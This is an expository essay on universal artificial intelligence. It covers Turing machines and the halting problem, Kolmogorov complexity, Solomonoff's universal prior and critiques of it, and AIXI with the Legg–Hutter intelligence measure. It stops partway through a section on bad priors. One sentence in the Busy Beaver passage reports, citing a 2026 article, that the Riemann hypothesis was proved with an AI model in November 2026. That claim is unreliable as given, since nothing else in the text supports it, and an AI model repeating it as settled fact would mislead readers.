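# Universal Artificial Intelligence and the Computational Limits of Idealised Agents

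## Programs, computability and agents: what the ideal is built from

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of an agent that learns and acts as well as possible, on average, over every world that a computer program could generate. Marcus Hutter introduced this agent, called AIXI, in 2000 by combining two older theories: Ray Solomonoff's 1964 account of how to predict data from an unknown source, and decision theory, which tells an agent how to act once it has the probabilities. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the result as a parameter-free theory whose major drawback is that no computer can run AIXI. Faster hardware would not help, because the theorem behind this limit applies to all programs. Later work has asked how uncomputable AIXI is, which weaker agents a computer can run, and whether the theory is relevant to the AI systems that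 people build.

The obstacle goes back to the 1930s, to the first exact description of what a computer is.

### Machines, and a question no program can answer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled computation on a person doing sums on squared paper. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many states and scans one square. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 … for ever, on every second square, and leaves the squares between free for rough work:

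| State | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | nothing | right | 1 |

A table like this is a finite piece of text, so it can be coded as a whole number. (For this machine Turing got 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.) All Turing machines can therefore be put in a single numbered list, and one machine can take another's table as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine, simulates that machine step by step, and prints the same digits. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with finite memory. In what follows, a program is a string of bits fed to a universal machine, and the reference machine is the universal machine chosen for measuring the length of programs. The Church–Turing thesis is the assumption that Turing machines can carry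 out every procedure a person could follow mechanically.

Some programs finish and others run forever, and no program can tell which in every case. Strachey (1965) gave a short proof of this in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details. Strachey's proof supposes that a routine T takes any program and always returns true if the program stops and false if it does not. Then we could write a program P that runs T on P itself. If T returns true, P goes into an endless loop. If T returns false, P stops. Either answer is wrong, so T cannot exist.

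The proof rules out a single method that decides whether any given program halts, but it is still possible to settle the question for individual programs, or even for many at once. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles it for all two-symbol, five-state machines that start on a blank tape. Discarding redundant transition tables reduced about 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789, and a computer-checked proof then decided every one. The machines that halt do so within 47,176,870 steps. General-purpose algorithms decided most of the machines that never halt, but 13 needed individual proofs, including one that enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

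With more states, the question soon involves hard mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that tests even numbers in turn and stops only if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 in 17 million lines of machine-checked code, which means that this machine runs for ever. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove that it never stops.

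### Degrees of uncomputability

No program can solve the halting problem outright, but programs can give several weaker grades of answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses these grades to measure how uncomputable an ideal agent is.

A function is computable if some program always finishes with the right value, to any desired precision. For example, a program can determine whether another program p stops within a million steps by running p for that long, but no program can determine for every p whether it ever stops.

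That second question is still lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach the answer from below with estimates that only rise. The answer is 1 if p stops and 0 if it never stops. The program starts with the estimate 0, runs p, and changes the estimate to 1 if p stops. The estimate ends up right for every p. An estimate of 1 is final, but while the estimate is 0, nobody watching can tell whether p will stop later or run for ever.

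The same thing happens with quantities between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a universal machine eventually stops when coin tosses supply its program. To approximate this probability, we can run all programs side by side, a few steps of each in turn, and add 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever a program of length n stops. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which also keeps the total from exceeding 1. The total climbs towards the true probability, but we can never tell how much is still to come. A quantity is upper semicomputable if it can be approximated in the same way by estimates that only fall.

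Limit computable is weaker again. Here the guesses may go up and down, so long as they eventually settle on the right answer. Take two programs and ask whether the first stops while the second runs for ever. Guess no at the start, switch to yes if the first program stops, and go back to no if the second one stops as well. The guess changes at most twice and ends up correct, but a yes and a no are now both provisional. Formally, f is limit computable if there is a computable function φ with

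$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x).$$

Leike and Hutter call such a φ an anytime algorithm, meaning that one can interrupt it at any time and take its current guess. The guess will be close to the truth if φ has run long enough, but one does not know how long that is.

Ordinary programs cannot even approach the answers to some harder questions, such as whether a program p stops on every possible input. Seeing p stop on the first thousand inputs doesn't settle whether it stops on the next, and no computable sequence of guesses converges to the correct answer for every p. Going further requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program stops on a given input. A machine with this oracle can compute exactly the limit computable functions. It can also search for an input on which p runs forever, and report one if it exists. If there is no such input,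 though, the search never ends, so a definite answer requires a second oracle that solves the halting problem for machines with the first. Machines with the second oracle have a halting problem of their own that they cannot solve, and so on without end. Logicians call the resulting series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy.

No program can list all and only the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a program could produce such a list, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so it is missing from the list. A program can list all programs, including those that never finish on some inputs, by writing out all bit strings in order. A theory that considers every computable hypothesis and has a program generate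 the list must therefore include some hypotheses that never finish. Solomonoff's theory, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous, includes them and as a result achieves only semicomputability.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The theory also needs a measure of how simple a hypothesis is, and it uses program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine U:

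$$K_U(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}.$$

A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The definition mentions a particular machine, and Hutter describes K as nearly independent of that choice. The argument takes two lines. If V is another universal machine, some fixed program c makes U imitate V. Put c in front of V's shortest program for x, and U outputs x, so

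$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+\ell(c).$$

Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, with another constant. Neither constant depends on x, so the choice of machine hardly matters for long strings. It can still decide which of two short strings counts as simpler, because the constant may be larger than the complexities being compared. For any string, one can even design a universal machine that has a one-bit program for it. The input 0 prints that string, and an input beginning with 1 runs the remaining bits as usual. The theorem therefore shows that complexity is nearly independent of the machine, but not that simplicity has an absolute scale.

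K is not computable either. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds n bits. Making n larger adds only a few digits to this program, so for a large enough n the program would be shorter than n bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs side by side and keeping the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. A shorter one may still be running, and whether it will ever finish is the halting question again.

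### Agents, rewards and value

Unlike a predictor, which only observes a sequence, an agent influences what comes next. The theory describes this interaction as a cycle. At step t the agent outputs an action $a_t$. The environment, meaning whatever responds to the agent's actions, returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In Leike and Hutter's version, the reward is a number between 0 and 1. Then step t + 1 begins. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to the next action. An environment assigns probabilities to the next percept, which may depend on the entire history but not on actions the agent has yet to take.

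This set-up does not require the current observation to contain everything relevant, or similar situations to recur, as many learning methods do. It is restrictive, however, in how it separates the agent from its environment. Hutter models them as two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts, while each keeps a private work tape that the other cannot access. The agent's thinking therefore happens outside the world it acts in, which is true of no physical agent. The reward comes from the environment because Hutter expected people to be part of that environment and wanted them to decide what counts as good.

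Rewards come at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. A discount function gives the reward at step k a weight $\gamma_k$, with weights whose sum is finite, so that an endless future still has a finite total. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, from step t onwards, is its expected discounted reward divided by the total remaining weight:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k.$$

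The division keeps value between 0 and 1. (The formula assumes an environment that never stops producing percepts. One that might fall silent needs more care.)

Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.2 at every step forever, and another gives nothing for ten steps and then 1 at every step after that. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the one before, the first button has value 0.2 and the second has value 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, so the agent should choose the second. At a factor of 0.8, the second button's value drops to about 0.11, and the agent should choose the first. The best policy changes with the discount even though the world stays the same. A simpler alternative to discounting is a fixed lifetime, in which every reward up to step m counts fully and later ones count for nothing.

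An agent that knows its environment and has a finite lifetime can find the best policy, given enough computation. It evaluates each possible action by averaging over the percepts that might follow, assuming it takes the best next action after each one, and so on to the end of its lifetime. Hutter says this is unremarkable. A real agent does not know its environment, so AIXI replaces the known environment with a weighted mixture of all computable environments.

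Hutter justifies defining AIXI, an agent that nobody can run, by supposing unlimited computing power and asking which problems remain. Perfect chess becomes trivial, since one can search the whole game, but driving a car does not, because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a search to start. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on AI beyond human level, treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence and states that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. Whether such an ideal can also guide engineering is less clear. Leike and Hutter hold that it must at least be limit computable, since otherwise no program could even approach it, and Sterkenburg has reservations about using Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for machine learning at all. Even if the ideal cannot guide engineering, defining it separates the question of what the best behaviour is from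 the question of how to compute it. Someone who has an answer to the first can then say how far any agent that does run falls short.

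## Solomonoff's predictor: an ideal learner that no computer can run

A learner that uses Bayes' rule needs a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive, but the rule does not determine which prior to use. Solomonoff took every program as a hypothesis and gave short programs more weight than long ones. On any data, the resulting predictor does almost as well as any program could, but no program can compute it. These two facts are connected, and people disagree about whether an uncomputable predictor can still serve as an ideal.

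### The universal prior

The data are a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time, and the predictor must assign a probability to each bit before it arrives. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the hope that people can code any real prediction problem in this form, from tomorrow's sunrise to next month's stock market.

To get a prior over such sequences, take a reference machine U that reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time, and never erases an output bit. Then let coin tosses supply the program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

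$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum covers every program p that makes U print output beginning with x, except those that merely add bits to a shorter program already in the sum. A string has high probability if some short program prints it, and having many programs that print it also raises its probability.

Prediction is then ordinary conditioning. The probability that a 1 comes next is

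$$M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)},$$

which is the share of weight, among the programs that have printed x so far, that goes on to print a 1. Some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. That makes M a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may fall short. One can rescale the two numbers, or treat the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends.

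M also includes hypotheses that involve chance. A program can begin with a description of another machine and leave the remaining coin tosses for that machine to use as its own source of randomness. M is therefore also a weighted mixture,

$$M(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),$$

where the predictors νᵢ include every computable probability distribution over sequences, and wᵢ is 2 to the power of minus the length of νᵢ's description. M itself is lower semicomputable, while its predictions, being ratios, are only limit computable.

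### After a thousand ones

Suppose the first 1,000 bits are all ones. Most programs have already printed something else and are ruled out. A program that treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin is still possible, but it gave this string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it has practically no weight left. The remaining programs include a short one that prints ones forever and others that switch to zeros after 1,000 ones, or 5,000, or a million. Of the programs that switch, only those that do so at exactly step 1,001 print a zero next, so they account for almost all of the probability of a zero.

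A program that prints 1,000 ones and then a zero needs the same printing loop, some instructions for leaving the loop, and the number 1,000. The instructions take the same few bits whatever the number is, and the number takes about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten of them divide it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Before any data came in, this program therefore had about a thousandth of the weight of the program that prints ones for ever. Both have predicted all 1,000 bits correctly, so the ratio has not changed, and M gives a zero as the next bit a probability of roughly one in a thousand.

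Ten bits is only the leading term, because the machine also has to detect where the number ends. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses a code that marks the end and takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits in total. For n = 1,000 that is about 18 bits, which would lower the odds to around one in 200,000, but 1,000 is a round number and may have a shorter description than its neighbours. These details don't change the trend. After a million ones, naming the switching point takes about 20 bits instead of ten, so M generally gives a higher probability to the next bit being a one as the run gets longer.

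### How much M can lose

The usual score for such predictions is log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred loses log₂(1/q) bits. A confident correct prediction loses almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit. If a zero followed those 1,000 ones, M would lose about ten bits, the number needed to specify the switching point. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the total loss of a predictor ν on a string x is log₂(1/ν(x)).

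Now compare M with any predictor ν that has weight w in the mixture. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is wν(x). So M(x) ≥ wν(x), and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left-hand side is the regret, the extra loss from having used M instead of ν. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) notes that the bound is the length of the program that makes the reference machine imitate ν. A predictor with a 10,000-bit program can therefore beat M by at most 10,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is. The proof assumes nothing about where x comes from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks every bit.

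Sterkenburg also describes the mixture as a way of pooling predictors. Its forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts. After each bit, every predictor's weight changes in proportion to the probability it gave to that bit. A predictor that has done badly soon has almost no influence on the forecast, but it can recover if it starts doing better than the rest.

If the data do come from a computable source, M also learns the source's own probabilities. Let μ be a computable probability distribution over infinite sequences. According to the convergence theorem, with μ-probability 1,

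$$M(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\ldots x_t)-\mu(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\ldots x_t)\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

The total error is finite too. To see this, average the regret bound over the sequences that μ produces, and use a standard inequality between log loss and squared error. The result is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_1\ldots x_t)-\mu(1\mid x_1\ldots x_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

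where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. For a source with a 100-bit description, the right-hand side is about 35. On average, then, M's probability can be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 steps, though the bound doesn't limit how late those steps may come. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) credits Solomonoff with proving in 1978 that the error is bounded, and with a later result that any predictor with this guarantee must be incomputable.

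### Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the underlying argument in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. No method can meet both requirements. The proof builds a sequence against any computable predictor p, one bit at a time. Each step computes the probability that p gives to a 1, then makes the next bit 1 if that probability is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

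By construction, p never assigns probability greater than ½ to the bit that actually occurs, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable because p is, and a program that runs p and predicts the opposite gets every bit right.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. If p always gives a probability of ½, the recipe produces only zeros. A more sensible predictor counts the ones so far and, if there are k of them in the first n bits, gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). For this predictor, the recipe produces 0 1 0 1 … for ever. When the counts of zeros and ones are equal, it outputs a 0. A 1 is then less probable than a 0, so it outputs a 1, which makes the counts equal again. One could add a detector for alternating bits to the counting rule, but the improved rule is still a computable predictor, so the recipe produces another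 sequence that defeats it.

M is exempt only because it isn't computable. The same recipe applied to M defines a sequence that M predicts badly, but no program can generate that sequence, so this doesn't contradict the convergence theorem.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg proved that every simple computable predictor fails on some simple sequence, even with unlimited time and data. Legg counts a sequence as learned if every prediction is right from some point on. Putnam's sequence inverts each of the predictor's answers, so its program consists of the predictor's own program plus a fixed number of bits. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is, up to a constant, no more complex than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

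About n bits are also enough. Legg's construction stores a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing for ever. To predict the next bit after k bits of data, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits each. It then takes its prediction from one whose first k bits match the data. At first, it may choose a program that later stalls. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that never stall can print k + 1 bits, and all those that match the data print the right sequence. With h stored, the predictor doesn't need to solve the halting problem, and h takes roughly n bits to write down.

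These are worst-case results. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself, such as a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore so slow to generate that Legg calls them practically impossible to compute. This makes the theorem less worrying for anyone predicting ordinary data, although the short predictor needs exponential time and so isn't usable either.

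Such powerful predictors exist for every n, but Legg's last theorem shows that every consistent formal system has some limit m. When n is above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program containing n could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be shorter than the predictor's complexity, which is the same kind of contradiction that shows K is uncomputable. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable systems, and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

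### The case against a universal prior

Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument to deny that there is a universal prior. Nobody can promise success on every sequence, since nature might not be computable. A more modest aim is to do as well as any method people could use, and people can only use computable methods. By the regret bound, a mixture of all computable predictors achieves this aim, but the mixture is not computable, so people could not use it. Levin's version of the theory, the M defined above, avoids this problem by enlarging the class of hypotheses until it contains its own mixture.

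Sterkenburg doubts that the methods in the enlarged class are usable. Someone who predicts with M must eventually stop approximating and commit to a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on Putnam's sequence. If no computable rule decides, M is not really usable. Anyone willing to drop computability could instead use the plain mixture of computable distributions, which is easier to interpret and has no missing probability.

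Critics also dispute the popular claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. The convergence theorem requires only that every hypothesis has positive weight. Sterkenburg points out that allowing any computable positive weights over Levin's hypotheses gives exactly the same class of universal priors, with no mention of program length. The weights affect how much extra loss M can incur before it predicts as well as a good rival, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the true source to have a short program.

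Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" that real systems could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this standard rules out no computable predictor, because for any such predictor, one can design a universal machine on which it counts as a finite approximation of M. On this view, designers would do better to ask what assumptions their learning method makes and when those assumptions hold.

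As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine matters most when data are scarce. Neth describes a "gruesome" universal machine, on which the program that switches to zeros after 1,000 ones is shorter than the one that prints only ones, so after 1,000 ones its version of M predicts a zero. (The name comes from "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.) Young notes that a bad enough machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Young also proves that a weighted mixture of all universal priors is another universal prior, so averaging over machines only replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights.

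Defenders of the theory usually reply that the predictions of any two universal machines' priors almost surely converge as data accumulate, because each prior includes the other with some positive weight. To the separate complaint that M is uncomputable, they reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that one cannot give both replies. By Putnam's argument, any approximation that we can run gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence. Another approximation may rule out a different sequence, because it uses another machine or cuts the search short in another way. Two priors are guaranteed to converge only if they agree about what has probability zero, so approximations that rule out different sequences have no such guarantee. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules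 out, it must also give positive probability to the two of them approaching maximal disagreement while seeing the same data.

One way out of the dilemma is to require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but they would then share an assumption about the world beyond its being computable, which Solomonoff's approach was meant to avoid. A referee suggested to Neth that a person could instead adopt M as their real prior and use the approximations only for calculation. Neth answers that a physical agent can probably only represent and act on a computable prior. The dilemma is hard to avoid if we want a guarantee that approximations will come to agree, but Neth's argument leaves open whether two sensible ones would diverge on ordinary data.

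### The information vantage point

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, agree that every learner needs a bias and ask whether any bias can be justified. Suppose f is an unknown function from the set {0, 1, …, 18} to itself, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, fits the data equally well and gives f(0) = 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and each possible value of f(0) occurs equally often among them. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because learning what kind of function to expect is itself a prediction problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

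Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that are accessible, whether or not they are simple in any absolute sense. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command. To model this kind of access, they give the machine U an extra read-only tape q that holds everything the observer can look up, such as a snapshot of the web. They call q an oracle, though it is ordinary stored data and need not answer halting questions. U together with q is the observer's information vantage point, and $M^q(x)$ is the probability that U prints x when coin tosses supply the program and the program can consult q. A modern predictor may take up gigabytes, but if it is on the tape, a short program can fetch it, so it has a large weight in $M^q$.

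Their Theorem 3 compares $M^q$ with a rival predictor $\mu_p$ whose code p can be of any length. For every string x,

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M^q(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\mu_p(x)}\;\le\;I^q(p:x)+c,\qquad I^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

Here $M^{p,q}$ is the same universal predictor with p added to its tape, so $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits of loss that access to p would save on x. The constant c depends only on U. To prove the bound, note that with p on the tape, a fixed piece of code can read p and run it, so $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a constant times $\mu_p(x)$. Replacing $\mu_p(x)$ with $M^{p,q}(x)$ in the regret then shows that the regret is at most $I^q(p:x)$ plus a constant.

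So a rival can beat $M^q$ by 1,000 bits only if its code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the data beyond what the observer already has. The older bound is looser because it counts the full length of the rival's code. If we attach a million random bits to a predictor's code, the older bound can grow by a million bits, while $I^q(p:x)$ typically hardly changes because the random bits are unrelated to $x$.

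Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program, even a randomised one, cannot be expected to produce a predictor that contains the missing information. If a program r generates a predictor p from the material on the tape, the expected value of $I^q(p:x)$ is at most the length of r plus a constant. To apply this to human engineers, they assume the physical Church–Turing thesis, that every physical process is computable. An engineer is then also a program, and can beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only through luck or access to more information.

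This partly answers the complaint about reference machines. An observer who knows of a better programming language than U's has an interpreter for it on the tape, and needs only a pointer to use it. But the predictor still depends on the choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, for finite stored data, $M^q$ is just the ordinary M of another universal machine with the data built in. People also still have to agree on U, and choose it well, to keep the constants small. The theorem does give a reason to prefer one machine over another, namely that the preferred machine reflects what the observer can access.

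They concede the rest of Neth's dilemma. $M^q$ is incomputable, so its guarantee does not carry over to an approximation that someone runs. They present $M^q$ as the optimum for unlimited computing power and give some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. They also don't claim that $M^q$ will predict accurately. If the world has no pattern that the observer could find, $M^q$ predicts badly, as does any other predictor with the same information. Some idealised predictors that are limit-computable can do much better than $M^q$, but only after waiting times that grow faster than any computable function.

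Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If we instead count wrong guesses and require $M^q$ to always name the bit it finds more likely, Putnam's recipe gives a sequence on which every guess is wrong. At least one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right half the time or more on the same sequence, and both are too short to contain any real information about it, so the bound fails. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the sequence is uncomputable and unlikely to arise naturally, and they speculate that a weaker bound may hold for other losses. They have not proved one, and many real problems require committing to one action.

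## AIXI: the agent that defines the upper bound on intelligence

AIXI applies Solomonoff's weighting of programs to the choice of actions. It considers every program that could be producing its experience and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent on one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

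Here k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.

### Reading the equation

It is easiest to start at the right-hand end. Each q is a program for the reference machine U and stands for a possible world: it reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would answer the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the percepts o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. The percepts before step k have already happened, so any program that would have printed something else drops out, and this is all that learning amounts to in AIXI. The programs that are left agree about the past and may disagree about the future. Each has the same weight as in the universal prior, 2 to the power of minus its length, and as there, the programs also cover worlds that involve chance. (They do not cover a world that contains AIXI itself, since AIXI is not computable.)

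The square bracket holds the reward still to come in one possible future. To its left, maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts, one pair for each remaining step, as they would for an agent that knew its environment. They alternate because the agent will see the percept at step k before it chooses the action at step k + 1. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance and could not plan to try a door and turn back if it is locked. The weights don't add up to one, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

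Hutter also gives an equivalent definition, which compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest average reward over the weighted programs. The possible actions and percepts, the lifetime m and the machine U together specify the agent. Hutter expected the choice of U to matter only slightly.

### Two buttons

Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history so far, and that the agent can press a left or a right button:

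| World | Program length | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 10 bits | 0.5 | 1 |

The weights are 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻¹⁰, a ratio of four to one, so B has probability 0.2. The agent learns nothing from pressing left, because the reward is the same in both worlds, but pressing right once shows the agent which world it is in.

Let n be the number of steps remaining, including this one. Pressing left every time earns 0.5n. The alternative is to press right now and then keep to whichever button turns out to be better. In world B this earns 1 at every step. In world A it earns nothing now and 0.5 at each of the n − 1 later steps. The expected total is

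$$0.2\,n+0.8\times0.5\,(n-1)=0.6\,n-0.4,$$

which is more than 0.5n exactly when n is greater than 4. With ten steps left, trying the right button is worth 5.6 and ignoring it is worth 5. With three steps left, the figures are 1.4 and 1.5. If the experiment is worth doing at all, AIXI does it at once, since each step of delay costs 0.1 on average.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. Pressing right has an expected immediate reward of only 0.2, against 0.5 for left, but AIXI still presses right when there is enough time left to use what it learns. If rewards are discounted instead of stopping at a fixed step, AIXI presses right when each step's weight is more than 0.75 times the previous step's.

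If B's program is d bits longer than A's, the same calculation shows that trying the right button is worthwhile only when more than 2ᵈ steps remain. This threshold is 1,024 steps for a difference of 10 bits and over a million for 20 bits. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine affects how readily AIXI experiments.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what informal definitions of intelligence have in common, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a number:

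$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Legg and Hutter weight the expected total reward of policy π in each computable environment μ by the simplicity of μ. The set E contains only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They prefer this restriction to geometric discounting, in which each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such limit there is a task that requires planning further ahead. The weight on each environment depends on its complexity rather than its difficulty, and a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

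IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time. Nobody can compute the exact score of either, because K is uncomputable, but researchers have built practical tests based on the same idea.

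AIXI has the highest possible score, and the proof is short. Write ξ for the weighted mixture of environments. A policy's expected reward in a mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the parts, so

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_\xi=\Upsilon(\text{AIXI}).$$

The last step holds because AIXI is defined as the policy that does best in ξ. The match is exact only if the score and the agent use the same environments, weights and discounting. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) ensures this by defining the score with AIXI's own mixture.

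The bound is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Whatever weights we chose, some policy would maximise the weighted sum or come as close to the maximum as we liked. Legg and Hutter say that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. The theorem gives us a reason to call AIXI the most intelligent agent only if we already think that Υ captures intelligence.

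### Losing in a particular world

The score is an average, so AIXI can do worse than another agent in any given world, as Hutter accepts. In world A with ten steps left, AIXI tries the right button and scores 4.5, while a machine that can only press left scores 5. A policy based on a better guess about the true environment will beat AIXI in that environment, but will probably do worse than AIXI in others.

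Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew.

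A trained model can beat AIXI because it starts with knowledge that AIXI lacks. Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge about our world, and says that a robot controlled by it would run out of battery without a teacher. A chess engine would easily beat an AIXI with no experience, which would first have to learn that its percepts describe a board. A fair comparison is between AIXI and a learning algorithm before training, or between a trained model and an AIXI whose history already contains the training data.

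An example from Hutter shows how often an agent can fail when it lacks information about its environment. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible actions, about a million, and only one ever gives a reward. Without further information, the agent has to try them one by one, and in any order the right action may come last. It may therefore fail about a million times in a world that takes only about 20 bits to describe. Solomonoff's predictor would lose only about 20 bits in total on a source of that complexity, so no agent, including AIXI, can have a comparable regret bound. But if the history already contains the right action in a readable form, very few attempts may be enough.

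### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the reference machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for AIXI. For any computable policy, such as "always press left", they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it yields a little reward.

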